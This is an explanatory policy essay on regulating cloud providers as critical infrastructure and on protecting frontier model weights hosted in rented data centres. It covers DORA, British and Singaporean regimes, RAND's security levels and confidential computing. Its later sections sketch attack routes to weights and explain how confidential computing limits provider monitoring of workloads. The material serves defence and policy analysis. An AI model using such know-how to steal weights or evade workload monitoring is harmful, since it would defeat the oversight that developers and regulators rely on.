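*Supervision* applies to the company that sells a product, whereas a security assessment covers the product itself. A supervisor follows the company for years, asks how it would recover from a failure, and presses it to correct weaknesses. Some of these are in systems that several products share, so assessors of single products can miss them.

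### Systemic dependence

Dependence on a cloud provider is *systemic* when so many organisations rely on the same provider, or the same part of it, that one failure could disrupt a whole sector. *Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud*, a 2023 report by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, attributes this risk to two features of the cloud.

*Compounded dependence* means that a wide range of organisations rely on a few shared systems, some of them obscure parts of the cloud. In December 2020, for example, Gmail, YouTube and Google Drive went down worldwide for about 45 minutes because Google had misallocated storage to the service that checks users' identities, which all three products needed.

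*Delegated control and visibility* means that customers no longer run the machines and can't see how they might fail. Netflix paid to spread its traffic across several Amazon data centres. When a storm cut the power to one of them in 2012, Netflix went down anyway, because Amazon's system for redirecting traffic had failed too.

Both features contributed to the Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025. According to Amazon, it began in Northern Virginia with two automated programs that update the internet addresses of a database called DynamoDB. The programs fell out of sync, and one deleted the addresses that the other had just put in place. Engineers restored the database within about three hours, but full recovery took about fifteen because other Amazon services depended on it, including the one that starts new virtual machines. The outage disrupted Snapchat, the game platform Roblox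 and, in Britain, Lloyds Bank and the tax authority's website.

The outage spread very widely but ended within a day. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2024) observed in *Cloud Reassurance*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, that cloud outages had generally not caused widespread, long-term interruptions. Insurers told them that the cloud had probably made small losses rarer and the largest possible loss bigger. The case for supervision therefore depends mostly on the possibility of an outage worse than any so far.

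Smaller failures are common, at least in finance. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) reports that outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual EU figures. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* reports that the European Central Bank traced about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks to such suppliers, and that malicious acts made up a fairly small share of the major incidents. A supervisor who looked only for hackers would miss faults like Amazon's.

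DFRLab suggests three questions for judging how deeply a sector depends on the cloud. Could it operate without the data it keeps there? Does it need computing on a scale that only a cloud can supply? Has it moved systems that must never stop to the cloud, and how long would any backup take to start? The same provider may host a bank's archive of old statements and its payment system, but only losing the payment system would be an emergency.

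### Supervision through customers

The least intrusive method is to regulate the provider's customers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's annotated copy of the relevant part, sets out what a bank must do when it uses outside technology. The bank remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations and must keep a register of all its technology contracts. Before signing a contract for an important function, it must consider whether it could replace the provider and whether it already relies on that provider too much.

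The contract must give the bank and its regulator the right to inspect the provider, and must require the provider to keep the service running for a transition period if the bank leaves. The bank also needs a tested plan for leaving.

These duties work reasonably well when a bank hires a small software company. A hyperscaler has far more bargaining power, and DORA's preamble says that financial firms often struggle to negotiate suitable terms or enforce the audit rights they have. Supervising customers one at a time also misses the combined effect of their choices. Fifty banks might each choose the same provider because it is the most reliable, and together create a single point of failure.

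### Designation as critical infrastructure

A government can also put an entire sector on a list of *critical infrastructure*. In the United States, the list covers sectors whose incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy or public health. Each sector has a federal agency that helps it manage risks. Listed sectors receive attention and assistance, but listing alone imposes few duties.

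Britain designated data centres as critical infrastructure in September 2024. The government promised operators help in emergencies, but the designation did not require them to hold a licence or undergo new inspections. In the United States, some people proposed adding cloud computing as a sector while the Biden administration was revising its critical infrastructure policy in 2023. The revised policy of April 2024 kept the existing sixteen sectors and did not create a separate one for the cloud.

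### How DORA selects providers for direct oversight

Under direct oversight, a public authority examines the provider itself. DORA gives this job to the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets. They couldn't designate anyone until the Commission had specified the criteria further, which it did in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024). The process then works as follows:

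1. The authorities collect the registers of contracts from financial firms, so they learn who uses whom from the customers and don't have to rely on the providers.
2. They assess how much harm a large failure would cause, how important the affected financial firms are, whether those firms use the provider for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. They have to consider all four criteria, and they look at a corporate group as a whole.
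3. They notify the provider, which has six weeks to respond.
4. If they confirm the designation, oversight begins within a month of the final notice. They update the list every year.

A provider that isn't on the list can apply to join it, and the authorities must decide within six months. A designated provider from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within twelve months, or financial firms may no longer use it.

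On 18 November 2025, four weeks after the Amazon outage, the European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical ICT third-party providers, which has 19 companies (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* adds Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP. The list includes telephone companies and sellers of financial data because the authorities select companies by how much the financial sector depends on them, whatever kind of technology they sell.

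### What DORA's overseers can do

Each provider has a *lead overseer*, the authority responsible for the financial firms that hold the largest share of assets among the provider's customers. The lead overseer writes a yearly plan and works with a team that includes staff from national regulators. It reviews the provider's physical security, management, testing, incident reports and recovery plans. It also checks whether customers can move their data and programs elsewhere.

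The lead overseer can demand documents, summon the provider's representatives, request records of data traffic, and enter and seal business premises. Outside the EU, it can inspect only if the provider consents and the country's authorities don't object. If either refuses, it must rely on the documents it can get. This limit matters because the largest cloud providers are American. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control the regulators will have over cloud providers, even though some EU subsidiaries are on the list.

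Within three months of an inspection, the lead overseer issues recommendations. It might ask for faster security updates, or for contract terms that make a single point of failure less likely. It can also advise a provider not to subcontract a critical function to a company outside the EU that poses a serious risk. The provider has 60 days to accept the recommendations or explain why it won't. If the explanation is inadequate, the overseer must normally name the provider publicly.

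The overseer can fine a provider for withholding information, blocking an inspection or failing to report on what it has done. It can't fine a provider for rejecting a recommendation. The maximum is 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of non-compliance, for up to six months. For a provider with a yearly turnover of €100 billion, that would be

1% × €100 billion ÷ 365 ≈ €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over six months.

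The maximum total is about half a per cent of annual turnover, which a hyperscaler could afford but would be unlikely to ignore. It would be much lower if the overseers could count only the turnover of a European subsidiary.

The strongest sanction again works through the customers. National regulators tell banks about the risks that the overseer has found, and can ultimately require them to end their contracts with the provider. Providers are designated partly because they are hard to replace, so this sanction is hardest to use against the providers that most need supervision. Ordering every European bank to leave Amazon could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent. The overseers will probably rely on publicity, pressure from customers and the providers' wish to stay on good terms with them.

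### The British regimes

Britain's equivalent for finance is the *critical third parties* regime. The Treasury selects the providers, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee them. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover British or European subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added the asset manager BlackRock, the data company Bloomberg, and the software and payments firms Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3.

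Oversight covers only the services on which the financial system relies. Within those limits, the British regulators have stronger powers than DORA's overseers, because the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets them make binding rules for a designated provider and direct it to act. The head of the Financial Conduct Authority defended the regime, saying that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system", as quoted in International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. The British and EU authorities agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on supervising the providers they share.

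The regime doesn't cover the public's dependence on the cloud outside finance. *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026) reports that nearly every British public body depends on American hyperscalers and that the government can't fully see inside those systems. A cloud failure that stopped hospitals but didn't affect banks would fall outside the financial regulators' remit.

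The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would fill part of this gap. It covers data centre operators, digital service providers and *managed service providers*, which run computer systems for other organisations. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that these firms would have to send regulators a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72. They would then have to identify customers likely to have been affected and keep them informed. The duty would include serious security breaches that hadn't yet interrupted any service. An amendment of 19 October is meant to help the government learn how cyber incidents involving AI occur, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, though later regulations would set the details.

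The bill was still going back and forth between the two houses of Parliament in late November, and the Lords were due to take it up again on 7 December. Singapore has gone further with a law passed in October, under which about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*).

| Regime | Who comes under it | Main powers or duties | Status |
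| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DORA oversight (EU) | 19 technology suppliers to finance | Inspections, recommendations, fines for obstruction | In operation; first list November 2025 |
| Critical third parties (UK) | Nine suppliers to finance, for certain services | Binding rules and directions | In operation since July 2026 |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Data centre operators, managed and digital service providers | Incident reports within 24 and 72 hours; notices to customers | In Parliament in late November 2026 |
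| Digital Infrastructure Bill (Singapore) | About two-thirds of the country's data centres | Licences; fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of local turnover | Passed October 2026 |

### The case for designation and the case against

The main argument for designating cloud providers as critical infrastructure is that they don't bear the full cost of their failures. When Amazon's cloud service goes down for a day, the company loses revenue and some goodwill, and it may owe its customers a partial refund. It doesn't compensate people whose wages arrive late or whose hospital appointments are cancelled. A provider will therefore tend to spend less on preventing rare disasters than the public would want.

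Customers also lack the information to correct this themselves. Pendleton and colleagues cite a February 2023 US Treasury report that found many financial institutions struggled to get details of providers' incidents, test results and shared software. A small hospital, with fewer staff than a bank, would probably struggle more. DFRLab wants policy to "shift the burden of transparency" to the providers, because nobody else can map the dependencies inside their systems. It would start by giving the agencies responsible for each critical sector the tools to find out how that sector uses the cloud, but it does not propose a complete system of regulation.

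*Why a Critical Infrastructure Designation for Cloud Won't Enhance Security*, an essay on the 2023 American debate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues against the designation. Its first objection is that cloud computing is hard to define. The term covers renting out servers, selling finished software and many tools in between, and companies increasingly process data on equipment near the user. A sector with such vague boundaries would contain companies that have little in common.

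This is a good objection to listing a sector, but DORA largely avoids it. The European authorities looked at what financial firms had bought and named the suppliers that mattered most, so they didn't have to define the cloud.

The essay also argues that designation would probably add little security. Providers already have commercial reasons to recover quickly, and a promise of government support might weaken them. Customers cause much of the data loss through mistakes such as leaving a storage folder open to the public. CSIS would therefore concentrate on clearer contracts, training and advice suited to each industry.

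Direct oversight of a few cloud providers seems justified for failures that reach many customers at once. Customers didn't cause the Amazon outage of 2025, and they couldn't have prevented the theft of Microsoft's signing key. Competition also puts little pressure on providers when switching takes years. Customers do make many of the mistakes, but a folder that one customer leaves open doesn't take down other customers. For an ordinary small company, security advice probably helps more than any critical-infrastructure designation. Designating the whole sector would add little beyond what Britain's designation did.

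Oversight could increase market concentration, because customers may treat a place on the official list as a seal of approval and choose designated providers. DORA keeps customers responsible for their own arrangements, which is meant to stop them from becoming complacent.

### Carnegie's proposals

Pendleton and colleagues proposed a *Cloud Resilience Framework* that the industry could adopt without waiting for a law. They distinguish the resilience *of* the cloud, which the provider must ensure, from resilience *in* the cloud, which depends on how customers build their systems and how many backups they pay for. Their framework has four parts:

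- Providers make public commitments on security and resilience.
- They demonstrate how their own systems would withstand and recover from failures.
- They work with customers and insurers on a *Resilience Maturity Model*, a common scale on which a customer could measure its own preparations.
- They hold exercises based on possible disasters, with outsiders taking part, which would serve as a stress test.

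Three hyperscalers took part in the study, so it draws on information that outsiders rarely get. Their involvement may also explain why the framework relies so much on voluntary action. The exercises look like the most useful part, because a plan for switching to another data centre is unproven until somebody tries it. Providers would have good reason to avoid tests they might fail in front of their customers, so regulators would probably have to require the hardest ones.

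Insurers have an important role in the study, since they can charge more to customers that prepare badly. One reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, estimated in 2022 that about 90% of cyber risk was uninsured. Reinsurers find cloud failures especially hard to price, because one event could produce claims from thousands of customers. Some people want governments to cover the most extreme losses, as the United States does for terrorism. Pendleton and colleagues point out that this wouldn't supply the missing information about providers and their customers. It could also make everyone less careful, unless the government covered only those who met a standard of preparation.

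They advise governments to make their rules more consistent, insist on better information about risks and help the insurance market develop. Consistency is increasingly relevant because Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle now answer to both EU and British authorities for much the same services.

### Should a training cluster count as critical?

The start-up with 10,000 H100s uses them only to train a model. If its data centre fails on day sixty, the idle chips cost it $480,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour. The loss may be ruinous, but it falls on the start-up and its investors. The cluster meets none of DFRLab's three tests, because no hospital or bank keeps data there, needs its capacity or would be affected if it stopped.

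Size does not make a training cluster critical infrastructure. An outage at a cluster a hundred times larger would lose more money but still wouldn't interrupt anyone's medical treatment or wages. Its model weights may need strong protection because of what a thief could do with them, but not because anyone depends on the cluster. The provider may be critical for other reasons, for example if the cluster and a hospital's records use the same login system. A supervisor should then examine the shared system.

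Rules based on buildings have a different scope. As introduced in November 2025, the British bill covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the operator uses the site only for its own business. With their servers, 10,000 H100s draw about 11 megawatts, so the bill would cover a British site that housed them, whatever they were used for. This is sensible for reporting break-ins, because a thief may copy a model's weights without interrupting any service. It would make less sense to require a training cluster to have the backup capacity of a payment system.

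### When hospitals and banks depend on the model

Once the start-up finishes training, it can use the same chips to serve the model. Suppose a hospital first uses the model to summarise patients' notes. If the service stops, doctors read the notes themselves, which takes longer. Two years later, the hospital relies on the model to decide which emergency patients to see first, and the nurses who used to do this have left. The chips and the weights may be the same, but patients could now die in an outage. The hospital has come to depend on the model through its own decisions, which the cloud provider may know nothing about.

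Supervisors should therefore designate the service rather than the cluster, as the British financial regime does. Developers also move chips between research and serving customers, so a list of critical buildings would soon be out of date. A supervisor could ask the developer of a critical model service how much spare capacity it has and how quickly it could divert chips from training in an emergency. The developer's contract with its cloud provider would matter too, since the provider might put its own needs first in a shortage.

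European financial regulators are already considering direct supervision of AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the 19 providers under DORA, but officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. There is no timetable. Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, said AI companies have expressed interest in joining the regime, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The companies may expect banks to prefer a supervised supplier, and DORA lets providers apply without waiting for the authorities to choose them.

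The authorities will first have to find out how much banks depend on each model. A bank may buy fraud-detection software from a company that uses Claude through Amazon. Such indirect reliance counts under DORA, but the bank may know only about the software company. The registers will show the connection only if each supplier discloses the next one in the chain.

A model can also fail in ways that a second data centre won't fix. Anthropic sells Claude through three clouds, so its customers could in principle switch if one went down. But when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after the US export order, having accounts with several clouds didn't help. A fault in the model itself would also affect customers on every cloud. The only backup in these cases is a different model, perhaps an open-weight one that the hospital can run itself, or staff who can still do the work. The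 hospital has to test that backup in advance, because another model may answer the same question differently.

DORA's overseers could check whether a developer had planned for such a withdrawal. They mainly assess whether services are secure and available, so they probably wouldn't discover that a model gave bad advice on loans. That would remain the bank's responsibility and its own regulator's concern.

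Backups matter for controlling dangerous AI as well as for keeping hospitals open. A government that needs to order the shutdown of a widely used model will hesitate if patients would suffer, much as FedRAMP hesitated to reject a Microsoft product that several agencies already used. Requiring hospitals and banks to regularly practise working without the model would make such an order easier to give.

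## Protecting frontier models hosted in the cloud

A rented training cluster may not be critical infrastructure, but the model weights it produces are worth stealing. After ninety days, the start-up with 10,000 H100s has used about $43 million of chip-hours to train a model whose weights would fit on one or two ordinary disks. Stealing a hospital's records from the cloud violates patients' privacy, but it doesn't enable the thieves to provide the hospital's services. Thieves who take the weights can use the whole model, remove its safeguards and pass on copies, and the start-up can't withdraw it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that they would need only the model's architecture, which they might infer from the weights, and enough compute to run it.

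Cloud providers usually encrypt data in storage and in transit. This protects archived data better than model weights, because chips have to work on decrypted weights, and in a training cluster they do so around the clock. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes several ways an attacker could reach the weights through the provider's infrastructure. Each server has a management controller, a small separate computer that the provider's staff use to restart the server and update its built-in software remotely. It works independently of the operating system, so the customer's security software may not notice an intruder using it. If the provider doesn't clear a chip's memory properly between jobs, the next customer may be able to read what is left. A supplier could also tamper with a server before it reaches the data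 center.

The defender's main advantage is the size of the weights. Nobody can memorise terabytes or pass them on in conversation, as an employee could with an algorithm, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A thief has to transfer the data, and the operator can limit how fast it leaves. Cutting the connection from ten gigabits a second to ten megabits would lengthen the theft of a two-terabyte model from 27 minutes to more than 18 days. The slower link could still carry roughly 300,000 tokens of replies a second, because text is so compact. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them cheap and extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. The limits would certainly slow a developer that regularly moves checkpoints between clouds.

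### RAND's five security levels

RAND consulted 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, from guessing a password to a military takeover of the building. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on the kind of attacker each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
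| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who pick targets at random | Login with a second factor; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing; limits on outgoing data built into hardware; four independent layers |
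| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders. That is a serious omission for a rented cluster, because the provider's administrators are insiders whom the developer didn't hire and can't supervise.

RAND intended its lists of measures as benchmarks for security teams, not as a complete standard. A company could adopt every measure in one category and still lose its model weights through another, for example because a researcher left a less secure copy on a different cloud. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

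### Where developers and data centres stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, judges the leading developers to be broadly at SL3. It notes that Anthropic has adopted some measures closer to SL4, such as letting only approved programs run on certain systems and limiting outgoing data. However, Anthropic enforces the data limit in the network, while SL4 requires it to be enforced in hardware. The essay also reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. The group is not known to have taken the model's weights, but a system at SL3 should be able to stop a misused contractor account.

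The SL3 estimate is one commentator's judgement, and no outside body publishes tests of developers against RAND's levels. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it aims to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal weights, but that it can't promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry, so the company seems to accept that the usual level of protection is too low.

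The levels also get harder to maintain as attackers' tools improve. According to the same essay, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. A criminal group with a strong AI model may soon be able to do what only a state could when RAND wrote its definitions.

Data centres are probably the weaker part. IAPS concluded, with input from 21 experts, that new AI data centres were not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and that building in protection would be cheaper for operators than adding it later. In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is now building its own. A developer that rents data centres has to get their owners to make the same improvements.

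### How confidential computing works

In the version of confidential computing that Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested, an Intel processor and Nvidia AI chips together create a protected area that the machine's owner can't read. For the start-up, it would work like this:

1. The provider starts a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. The provider's own operating system never has the keys.
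2. The AI chips start in a confidential mode. They encrypt the data that pass between them and the processor, and between one AI chip and another.
3. The hardware takes a *measurement* of the software loaded at launch, a kind of fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The start-up checks the signature from its own office and compares the measurement with the one it expects. This is *remote attestation*.
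5. If they match, the start-up sends the key that decrypts its weights. If they don't, it keeps the key, and the provider has only an encrypted file.

The provider can then no longer read the weights, the training data, users' questions or the model's replies.

Estimates of the cost in speed vary widely.

| Test | Hardware and task | Loss of throughput |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100, inference | 4–8% |
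| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) | One H100, inference with many simultaneous requests | 11.5–20.2% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, inference with well-configured software | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they explain its causes in detail. Each instruction that the processor sends to an AI chip takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. Standard software sends so many small instructions for every token that it can lose 30 to 40% of its speed. In one synthetic test with 181 instructions per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the researchers bundled the instructions into one, confidential mode made the step only 4% longer.

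Bundling doesn't help as much with training, where the loss comes from encrypting the traffic between chips. If the start-up lost 10 to 13% of its throughput, its ninety-day run would take 100 to 103 days and cost $5 million to $6 million more. That is a lot for a start-up, but a modest price for protecting a $43 million asset. The loss could be higher with 10,000 chips, because the test covered a single server and did not measure traffic between servers.

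### What confidential computing doesn't stop

The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step, but in mid-2024 they didn't consider it ready for production. It has improved since, though important gaps remain. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) says that chipmakers don't design the current commercial versions to resist physical attacks. It also says that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the ordinary processor next to them to isolate memory and verify code, so a weakness in that processor can expose the model's weights.

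In 2025, the academic project TEE.fail demonstrated a physical attack on confidential computing, using inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to extract attestation keys. With such a key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine look protected, and the developer would send it the model weights. A cloud provider's technicians have the physical access this attack requires. Confidential computing therefore currently protects better against a remote intruder or a curious administrator than against a determined insider who can reach the servers.

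Attestation also shows only which software started. If the start-up's approved program has a flaw, an attacker can exploit it and the measurement will still match. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could also combine several permitted operations to get data out. Someone who steals the start-up's keys or bribes one of its engineers doesn't need to break the hardware.

### Legal duties to protect the weights

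Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model exceeds the training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must normally ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, even if another company owns the building. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The code asks them to state which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. Its measures include confidential computing and a register of every device that holds the model's weights, but signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aim.

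METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that the code expects developers' safety frameworks to go beyond best practice. This expectation is hard to apply to data centres because, according to Guo and Tomlinson, the field has no established best practices yet.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure and doesn't set a minimum level of security. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. They must report a theft of weights to the state within 15 days, but only if it results in death or injury. This limit is strange because the authorities could do most to prevent harm before anyone is hurt. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a federal framework that would treat any unauthorised copying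 of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

Unusually, the AI Diffusion Rule placed conditions on the data centre. To import chips in large numbers under its special authorisations, an operator would have had to meet the cybersecurity requirements of FedRAMP's High level, secure its buildings, screen its staff and limit its reliance on suppliers in arms-embargoed countries. This was a sensible use of the government's bargaining power, because access to chips is a stronger incentive for operators than certification. But RAND lists compliance with FedRAMP High as one of many SL4 measures, so an approved site could still have been well below SL4. BIS abandoned the rule before operators had to comply.

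Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 gives cloud providers a duty specific to model weights. Their obligations come from contracts and general security law, such as the EU's NIS2 directive, which requires cloud providers to manage cyber risks and report significant incidents.

### A theft through the administration system

Suppose the start-up rents its 10,000 H100s from a European provider without confidential computing and plans to sell its model in the EU. On day eighty-five, an attacker finds a fault in the system that the provider's staff use to manage servers. The attacker takes over several machines from below the operating system, reads the weights from memory and copies two terabytes to a server abroad.

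The fault is in a layer that only the provider can change, so under shared responsibility the provider should have prevented it. But the provider's contract may limit compensation to a refund of some chip-hours, worth far less than the loss. The start-up also had a duty. Its run comes to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, so a regulator could ask why it chose this provider, whether it had looked into the administration system and why it hadn't turned on confidential computing. Confidential computing would probably have left the attacker with only encrypted data, unless the fault also affected the chips' own security.

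The start-up might be the last to learn of the theft, because its software runs above the level of the attack and its logs could look normal. The provider's meter would record two terabytes leaving the cluster, but researchers often move checkpoints of that size, and the provider doesn't know what the files contain. The provider would most likely discover the theft by investigating its own administration system, perhaps months later. In the 2023 attack on Microsoft, a customer found the intrusion because it had paid for better logs. If weights leave through the provider's private management network, the customer may not be able to buy logs that would show it.

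Under NIS2, the provider must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform affected customers where appropriate. If the start-up has signed the EU code, it must report the theft of its weights within five days of learning about it. In California it would not have to report anything, because the model was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer with a larger model wouldn't have to either, as long as nobody had been hurt.

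The public might never find out about a breach. According to IAPS, OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the hacker was acting alone. A good contract would require the provider to report any intrusion into its administration system within hours, whether or not it believes anyone reached the weights, and to share the logs. It would also set an automatic limit on outgoing data that could be lifted only if both the start-up and the provider agreed. Few small customers could negotiate such terms, which is a good reason to make them a legal minimum.

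### New standards for AI data centres

NIST may eventually write such a minimum. A NIST workshop agenda (2026) lists talks on a proposed SL3 standard from RAND, an SL5 standard and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends adding AI-specific requirements to an existing catalogue until a separate standard is ready. It warns that some ordinary monitoring tools may not be able to handle the amount of data inside an AI cluster, and that stopping a cluster to investigate wastes expensive computing time.

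The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the most ambitious. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion to spend. The developer would keep its model weights in enclaves, each inside one building and cut off from the internet. Only approved, signed code could run there. Staff would move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might prevent the developer from training one model across several sites.

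These rules would remove most of the cloud's usual flexibility. A developer like Anthropic couldn't simply move a model to whichever supplier had spare chips. The draft is mainly for companies that are close to automating AI research, which use their most valuable models internally and don't need to keep them online. It aims to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it acknowledges that they may need government help to vet staff.

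In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation reduced productivity, and it planned to run some inference in isolation soon. The prototypes lacked physical security to match their network isolation, so they provide more evidence about how practical isolation is than about how well it protects against a state.

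RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites for running finished models. They would use *data diodes*, devices that let data travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that the most important components work as designed. The study says operators could build these sites now with proven technology, although RAND had called SL5 unattainable two years earlier. The new proposal is narrower, with fixed software, few connections and restricted access to the building. Such a site would suit an intelligence agency or an emergency service, but not a chatbot with millions of users or a laboratory that changes its code every hour.

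Governments would probably have to pay for some of this. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that market forces won't be enough and calls for a national effort. One reason, according to IAPS, is that the company bears only part of the harm, which is also true of cloud outages. IAPS wants public funding for research on neglected problems, such as chips that leak secrets through their power use or radio emissions.

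A standard also needs someone to enforce it. In a separate study of compliance, RAND outlines four options: binding government standards for high-risk developers, government approval of developers that sell to federal agencies, certification by an industry consortium, and self-regulation with government support. Approval for federal sales would be easiest to start, but like FedRAMP, it would not cover developers and clouds without federal customers. Binding standards seem better for the few clusters that hold the most dangerous models, as long as they apply to the cloud provider as well as the developer. Otherwise the developer would be responsible for the provider's administration system, which it isn't allowed to inspect.

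### Hiding workloads and monitoring them

Confidential computing worsens the conflict between security and monitoring. It protects an honest developer's work from corrupt employees and intruders at the cloud provider. But it also limits what the provider can tell a regulator, and it would give the same protection to a thief who rented chips to run stolen weights.

Confidential computing interferes less with compute accounting than with other kinds of monitoring. Confidential mode switches off Nvidia's tools for tracing activity inside the chips, because those tools could leak protected data, so a provider loses its most precise evidence for telling one workload from another. But Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode didn't increase power use, so a provider can still make rough estimates from electricity use, billing records and network traffic. A regulator can use these estimates,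 without opening the protected area, to find out whether a customer could have crossed 10²⁶ FLOP.

To learn more, a regulator could use attestation itself. The developer would run a small measuring program next to its workload, inside the protected area. The program might report the total number of operations, or whether the weights were changing, which would indicate training. Attestation would prove to the regulator that nobody had altered the program, and the provider would pass on the signed result without seeing anything else. The developer and the regulator would both have to inspect the program beforehand to check that it measures the right thing and doesn't leak the weights. The program couldn't detect jobs that the developer ran on other machines, so the provider would still have to confirm the number of chips.

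Parts of such a system exist. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks, during normal service, whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic built it to detect tampering, but a similar check could show a regulator that a developer was serving the model it had declared rather than an untested one. So far, Anthropic is checking only its own systems, but a regulator would need a version that a dishonest developer couldn't fool.

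Misuse is harder to monitor this way, because someone has to judge the content of questions and replies. The developer can run its misuse filters inside the protected area, where the cloud provider can't read the conversations. But this only works if the developer wants to catch misuse, so it doesn't cover a customer who rents bare machines and runs an open-weight or stolen model without filters. For those customers, the provider could offer confidential computing on a large cluster only after a full identity check, or only if they run the attested measuring program. Small customers, such as a clinic that runs one server with patients' data, could keep their privacy without meeting either condition.

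## Jurisdiction, market power and access to compute

Confidential computing can keep a provider's staff from reading a developer's model, but it can't stop a government from ordering the provider to close the account. Suppose the start-up with 10,000 H100s is based in Lyon and rents them from Amazon in Frankfurt. An American court can order Amazon to hand over the start-up's files, even though they are in Germany. Amazon's market power affects what the start-up pays and how easily it can leave. And if Amazon has no spare chips in Frankfurt, the start-up can't train its model there. European politicians often discuss all three problems as "digital sovereignty", but a law that solves one may not help with the others, or may make them worse.

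### The CLOUD Act

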